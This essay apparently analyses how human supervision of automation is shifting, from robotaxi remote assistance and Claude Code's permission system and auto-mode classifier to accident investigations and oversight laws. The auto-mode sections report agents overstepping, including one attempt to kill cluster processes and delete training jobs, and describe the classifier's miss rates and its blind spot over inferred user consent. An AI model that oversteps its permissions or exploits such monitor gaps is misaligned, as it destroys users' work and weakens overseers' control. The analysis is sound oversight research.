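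The total amount of work does not explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a 30-second request, the requests would have added up to 58 hours of work, which 70 assistants could finish in 50 minutes. Waymo may have had fewer people on duty that day, or too few with the right training. Many requests may also have arrived within minutes of each other, or taken much longer than usual. They might have taken longer because some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing one could require moving another first, which is hard for assistants who handle each car separately.

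Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account partly supports this view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet. Such requests can block streets when hundreds of cars make them instead of a few dozen.

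Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduced the need for human confirmation, because waiting for a person had become a hazard. The change fits the organisational explanation for delay, since the cars could often cross the junctions but an old rule still made some of them wait. However, Waymo has an interest in blaming excessive caution, and it has not disclosed how many of the waiting cars would have crossed correctly without confirmation. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also declined to say how long its cars had blocked the streets or when it would have more capacity to respond.

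Zoox instead tracks how busy its assistants are and can bring in more staff or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. During a blackout, making fewer robotaxis available would limit new trips but would not help cars that had already stopped in the road.

### New rules for remote staff

Senator Edward J. Markey's proposals in Congress would produce more information. His office announced that he would introduce a bill setting standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for transmission delays and for reporting. A few days before the investigation began, he had introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Stoppage reports would cover an event like the blackout, but not requests that someone answered before the car had to stop.

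An early version of California's Senate Bill 1246 went further and would have required one remote assistant or driver for every five passenger cars at all times. For all 3,000 Waymo cars, that would mean 600 people on duty instead of 70. The Assembly committee's analysis discussed the ratio alongside Bogg and Birrell's finding that people monitored best with five to seven cars. But that finding is about continuous watching, so it is a poor guide to how many people should answer requests.

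The industry's trade association opposed writing any ratio into law, and the version the governor signed on 30 September 2026 contains none. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a company must have, from July 2028, enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in its own planning and enough staff to respond immediately to every request.

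These requirements address bursts of requests more directly than a fixed ratio would. But each company estimates its own largest burst, and one that had not foreseen a citywide blackout would have planned for too few requests. The law also makes an exception when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars, which a long power cut could cause. Remote *drivers* must be in the United States, but remote assistants can work elsewhere, so Waymo can keep its centres in the Philippines. The law also drops the earlier version's monthly count of how often remote staff took control. Companies will have to report stoppages and their responses to emergencies, but the public may still not learn how often the cars request help.

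Another California rule, in force since July 2026, gives a person more authority than remote assistance does. Companies must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, and whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car or get it moved. Like someone on the loop, that person can act without a request from the car, but they rely on a police officer or firefighter to notice the problem.

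### The freeway pause of November 2026

Remote assistance works only if the car recognises that it needs help. In April and May 2026, some of Waymo's cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway rides resumed in July.

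The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

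A car that misidentifies a closed lane as open won't request help, so hiring more assistants to answer requests would not solve this problem. Someone watching the car might notice the error, but watching continuously would take many more people. For freeway tests, the company has instead put trained specialists back behind the wheel.

Waymo's robotaxis kept running on city streets, so the company has returned to close human supervision on only one type of road. This supports the reliability explanation, since the cars' errors prompted the change. The law also affected the extent of the change. Until April 2026, the department could respond to a breach of its rules only by suspending or revoking a company's permit. New regulations then allowed it to restrict particular types of road, areas or hours, which makes it easier to withdraw a machine's independence only where it performs badly.

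### What programmers do as they gain experience

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can change how closely they supervise it by changing a setting. They don't need a regulator's permission or, often, a new job description, so their choices show how quickly people stop requiring an agent to get their approval when there are few barriers to doing so.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of a coding agent in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions.

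Interruptions also became more common with experience. A turn lasted from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

That is probably true of many users, but the figures exaggerate it for two reasons. A new user can refuse a command when the agent asks for approval, while a user who has turned off approval has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be corrections that people previously made by refusing. Interruptions are also a poor measure of how often users catch mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions happened because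 the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced group is also self-selected. People who lose work to the agent early on may stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions are likely to be people for whom it worked well. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time on similar work to establish that experience changes behaviour.

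Claude can also stop to ask the user a question. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. This resembles remote assistance and has the same weakness, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

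### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy a model can handle and the autonomy people give it. If such a gap exists, users are restricting the agent more than its abilities require, much as an approval rule can restrict a valve controller that has become reliable.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the threshold for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The threshold rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. It should have jumped at each release if the models' ability had been the only limit, so the smooth rise suggests that people were gradually trusting the agent with longer work that existing models could already do.

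A smooth trend is weak evidence for this, though. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and users do not all switch to a new model at once, so a sudden improvement could look gradual. The company also improved the software around the model every day. After mid-January the plotted figure fell somewhat while the number of users doubled, which shows how much the figure depends on who is using the product.

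Data from outside Anthropic look less smooth. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers customers of a company that sells software for managing engineering teams. In spring 2026, the threshold for their longest 0.1% of turns was between 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. With the next model, Opus 4.7, the threshold rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. The new model's effect on how long people let the agent run was mostly temporary.

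Jellyfish also found that some long runs involved little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and deployment to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything. Long run times can therefore come from slow testing and deployment as well as from trust in the agent.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff evidently intervened less without getting worse results. But the models improved over the same months, so the figures cannot show whether people could safely have intervened less before then.

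### Why run times cannot be compared with time horizons

Anthropic also compared its run times with tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Anthropic's comparison, had a time horizon of nearly five hours. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, as METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

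The 27-hour time horizon is measured in hours of human work, while run time is how long the agent takes by the clock, so runs of an hour or two don't mean that people use only a small fraction of the autonomy available. If an agent can do 27 hours of human work in 90 minutes, a 90-minute run may use its whole time horizon. A faster model would also make runs shorter without making the agent any less independent.

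METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, whereas Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it. A 50% success rate is too low for much unsupervised work. A programmer who delegates only tasks the agent will get right 95% of the time has to choose shorter ones, and may already be giving it as much autonomy as is sensible.

There is probably some overhang, though its size is unknown. People take time to learn what a new tool can do, and the models have improved greatly since Anthropic's study. A better way to measure the overhang would be to give some users' agents more freedom than others, keep the model and tasks the same, and compare the results.

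### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reported that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives the figure as 93%. These high rates don't prove that users approve requests without reading them, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The 1,053-tester experiment is stronger evidence of inattention, because people in it approved most of the planted dangerous commands.

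The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. A plan usually covers a whole task, and programmers tend to have opinions about how to do it. Requests to run commands arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. The 39% shows that users will refuse when a question interests them, which supports asking less often and about larger decisions. It does not show that they detect danger better in plans than in commands, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

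Many users had also given the agent permissions so broad that it seldom had to ask. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission system off.

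Approval was still the official default, but a large share of users had already abandoned it. With the permission system off, no person or program checked the agent's actions before it took them, so these users probably gave it more freedom than was safe. The same product could therefore have a deployment overhang among cautious users and too little oversight among others.

### From human approval to an automatic check

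Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Large organisations and customers using its API still had to choose it. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week.

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because programmers normally keep earlier versions that they can restore. The automatic check, or classifier, judges only riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives what the user wrote and the action the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

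The classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a more careful check on anything flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both checks could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

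In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Under the old default, the user could have decided when prompted. In auto mode, the classifier has to infer from earlier instructions what the user would allow, so those instructions need to be more precise.

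Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share them. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so if the safety systems had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, such harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall. The result agrees with the controlled experiment but adds less support than it first appears to.

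### Who is on the loop in auto mode

In auto mode, a machine, instead of the user, approves the agent's actions. The user can still interrupt the agent, but is on the loop only while watching it.

For short tasks this is often realistic, since half of all turns last less than a minute. Long runs get much less attention. Jellyfish classed a turn as lightly supervised if a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, which was true of 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns but only 9% of the shortest 90%. Nuro, one of the companies that Markey questioned about remote assistance, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and the finished code is ready for review by morning. While its engineers sleep, the classifier is the main check on each action. The engineers set the limits beforehand and approve the completed work rather than each command.

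Even an attentive supervisor could not do everything the classifier does. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed running AI training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A supervisor might have had only seconds to react, and interrupting the agent afterwards would not have restored the jobs.

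The person has therefore moved onto the loop, though a machine now does part of the supervising on long tasks. It is too early to tell how well this works. The February study measured interruptions before auto mode became the default, and people who no longer expect the agent to ask may watch it more closely or stop watching. Anthropic, which profits when customers use its agents for longer, argued in that study against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Its experiments support that position, but they don't establish how much human attention long runs still need.

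Programming may also be a field where people can unusually easily stop approving each action. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its API. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and restore an earlier version if it doesn't, whereas checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an overnight run of 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones.

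## Accident reports, blame and the law

Investigators of serious failures often reconstruct what the machine did, and what the people responsible for it could have done, in far more detail than companies publish about ordinary operation. Four investigations of a refinery, a missile system, a test car and a robotaxi show how supervision and approval can each break down. They also show whom officials blame, which is relevant to the claim that employers keep people in the loop so that someone can answer for the outcome.

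### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The outlet valve of one vessel had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in and eventually overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The system could not handle so much liquid, and a corroded pipe then broke.

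The operators were on the loop and had hours to stop the flow. But their screens showed the plant in separate parts, with no overview for comparing what entered the vessel with what left it. In the last eleven minutes, two operators received 275 alarms. Under later guidance, ten alarms in ten minutes is manageable. At five seconds per alarm, just reading and acknowledging them would have taken both operators the entire eleven minutes.

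In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive blames poor maintenance, the screens, the number of alarms and a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. An early shutdown would have required someone with the authority and willingness to stop production before anyone had found the faulty valve.

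### The Patriot strikes, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, and the descending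 Tornado met them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because its transponder had lost power with no warning to the crew.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

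According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves. Human approval failed here because the people giving it had almost no information they could use to contradict the computer.

Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor found no ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

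A 2004 Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database reports US Central Command's simpler conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft. If his account is right, commanders had improvised an approval step in which an order to get ready also counted as consent to fire, and the person giving the order did not realise they were giving consent.

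The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley adds that earlier tests had shown that the computer tended to misclassify targets, but operators' training never included this information. He warned against blaming crews too much for doing what the Army had trained them to do.

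### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

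| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", discarding her past movements at each change | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but does not expect her to enter the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
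| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Uber had programmed the one-second pause to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. The pause also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the car did not signal when the pause began. The alert sounded only when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

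An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, enough to prevent the crash. But the operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and the operator's personal phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. Operators were supposed to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

Uber had removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings.

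The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### The Austin school bus, 2026

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside came upon a school bus loading children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and three other vehicles drove past the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account,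 reports no collision.

The car had done the right thing until a person gave it a wrong answer. It would not have needed to ask for help if it had waited for the stop arms to fold. The companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned had all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argued that this case casts doubt on that claim. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors, but it can less easily reject an answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

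The NTSB's preliminary account does not establish a probable cause, what the assistant could see, or how long they had to answer. A blurred image, a badly placed camera or a hurried glance would each call for a different remedy. The assistant was in the United States, so Waymo's use of staff abroad does not explain the mistake.

The software was not dependable without the assistant either. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that, before Waymo's December recall, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by its cars since the school year began.

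### Why accidents cannot give failure rates

Readers cannot work out how often supervisors fail from accident reports alone. They also need a count of the emergencies that supervisors handled safely, and investigators rarely write a report about a supervisor who took over in time. If supervisors handled 990 of 1,000 emergencies safely, the ten accident reports would all describe a supervisor who failed. If they handled only 500 safely, there would be more reports, but each would read much the same.

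The Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends heavily on the denominator. Two of the 11 engagements by US units (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but that is only about one for every 20,000 of the coalition's 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault could cause a tragedy. To judge the crews, one would need to know how often they saw a friendly aircraft marked as hostile and held their fire, which none of these figures measures.

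Uber's records are similarly incomplete. The company identified 18 operators who broke its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. But managers usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number could have been much higher.

To measure supervision, a company would have to log every takeover and estimate what would have happened without it. It could check remote assistants' answers by comparing a random sample with the full video. Accident reports are better evidence of how a failure can happen and which protections were missing when it did.

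### The operator and the company

The Tempe operator faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had already reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

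The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers, because responsibility falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over the system's behaviour. Public accounts then describe a human error, with less attention to the decisions that made it likely.

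Tempe fits the idea in several respects. Uber chose the software, the crew size and the amount of checking, and the operator controlled none of these. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the organisation's actions and decisions, as Insurance Journal reported in *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The board wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A commentary on the human-factors site Visual Expert therefore called it surprising that the board named a failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's decisions only as contributing factors.

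But the operator had more control than Elish's phrase implies. Looking up would probably have saved Herzberg's life, and streaming a show was a choice as well as a lapse of attention. The NTSB treated the long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which makes it foreseeable but does not excuse it. The operator and the company could both deserve blame, and the main reason to criticize the legal result is that only the operator was prosecuted.

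Investigators also have to choose what to call the probable cause. An attentive operator, Volvo's emergency braking or a second crew member might each have prevented the death, and the physics of the crash doesn't determine which absence was the probable cause and which were contributing factors. The NTSB says its investigations do not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages, but newspapers and the public rarely distinguish probable cause from fault.

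Investigators do not always blame the person closest to the accident. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was not negligent, and it disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). After the F/A-18 was lost, however, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards. At Milford Haven, the Health and Safety Executive mainly criticised equipment and management.

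Blame in the Austin case could still fall on either the assistant or Waymo. The assistant's one-word answer is easy to blame, but Waymo had decided how to word the question and what the car would do with the reply. Waymo had also refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving during school-bus hours, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

### What four laws require

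Lawmakers often respond to automation by requiring human oversight, but they rarely require a person to approve each action.

| Rule | Approval, supervision or neither | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supervision of high-risk systems, plus approval for some biometric identification | Original start date 2 August 2026, with a proposal to postpone it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervision of self-driving machinery, where relevant | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
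| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A human decision by default, with exceptions | In application since 25 May 2018 |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Neither as a general rule | Issued in 2012, revised in January 2023 |

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), disregard their output and stop them. The article requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration and border control.

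In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the latest version of the Act before relying on the original date.

The Machinery Regulation, which covers machines such as driverless trucks in a warehouse or on a farm, is more specific about what a supervisor needs. Where supervision is relevant, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and an alert when a dangerous situation calls for intervention. The supervisor may stop or restart the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run when the supervisory function is off. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, so the regulation allows on-the-loop control, under conditions that would have been useful to the operators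 at Milford Haven.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm can automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

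European regulators have said that a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm", because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In that case, adding a nominal human reviewer at the lender would not avoid the rule.

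Directive 3000.09 requires weapons designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but they do not approve each shot. The directive exempts from this approval certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks that come too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle one by one.

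A vague requirement for human control can have little effect. Air-defence systems such as Patriot had long operated under a rule of "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users insisted they met it, even if that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

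### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, makes a more general criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and found that they depend on people doing things that research suggests people cannot do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. He argues that such rules are harmful because they legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an inaccurate risk score by pointing to the official who reviews it, and that official takes the blame if the score causes harm.

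The experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw supports the first part of this argument. So does the Tornado case, in which approval added little because the crew had little independent information. It is harder to establish whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise reject, because that requires knowing what the agencies would have done without the rules.

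Defenders of these rules can reply that oversight also gives people the authority to stop a machine. Without that authority, an employee who halts a profitable system on a suspicion may have to justify the lost output to a manager. The Milford Haven accident supports this reply, because the plant kept running when it should have shut down. After the Tempe crash, Uber began allowing any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern. Such authority can be valuable even if people are poor at checking individual decisions, since they can notice that a machine keeps making mistakes without catching every one.

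This reply supports a narrower rule than many of the policies Green criticised. It justifies a right to stop the system and protection for anyone who uses that right, but not treating a person's presence as proof that each decision is sound. Green's own proposal is compatible with this rule. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice, and then submit its case to public review. Such a test would have been difficult for Uber, whose cameras could have shown whether its operators were watching the road.

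### Did the rules delay supervision?

If employers keep human approval because of accountability, we would expect legal rules to hold back machines that are otherwise ready. The four laws only partly support this. Most of their provisions accept supervision in place of approval, so they cannot explain why an operator at a chemical plant must still approve the opening of a valve. The two newest laws also came too late to explain the decades of delay before them.

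Article 22 is the legal rule most likely to slow the shift to human-on-the-loop control. It applies even if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a loan officer, so a bank may have to keep a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. The rule is still defensible, because a rejected applicant may need someone who can listen to an explanation the algorithm did not take into account, and a low average error rate does little for an applicant whose case was decided wrongly.

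State rules affected where Uber's test cars drove more than how closely people supervised them. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 of the cars because Uber had refused to apply for a testing permit. Rather than apply, Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which welcomed them, though it did obtain a California permit a few months later. The cars had operators behind the wheel in both states, so the move is not evidence that California's rule kept people in the loop.

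Arizona's light oversight may have let Uber reduce supervision too soon. No state official had to approve the change from two operators to one. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have experts review the plan before testing began. By then Uber had responded to the same danger by putting a second person back in each car when it resumed testing, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph.

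After the second strike, the Air Force put a human back in the loop by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley considered the restriction impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask. It did no harm in 2003 only because no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. This caution seems justified, because tests of newer software were still producing incidents like those of 2003.

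Uncertain liability can speed up the move from human approval to supervision. An employer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to keep requiring approval or to invest in better supervision. But if prosecutors and the public are likely to blame the supervisor, the employer bears less of the cost when supervision fails, and cutting staff looks cheaper than it is. Uber saved wages by removing the second operator from each car. The remaining operators had more work, and one of them later faced the criminal charge.
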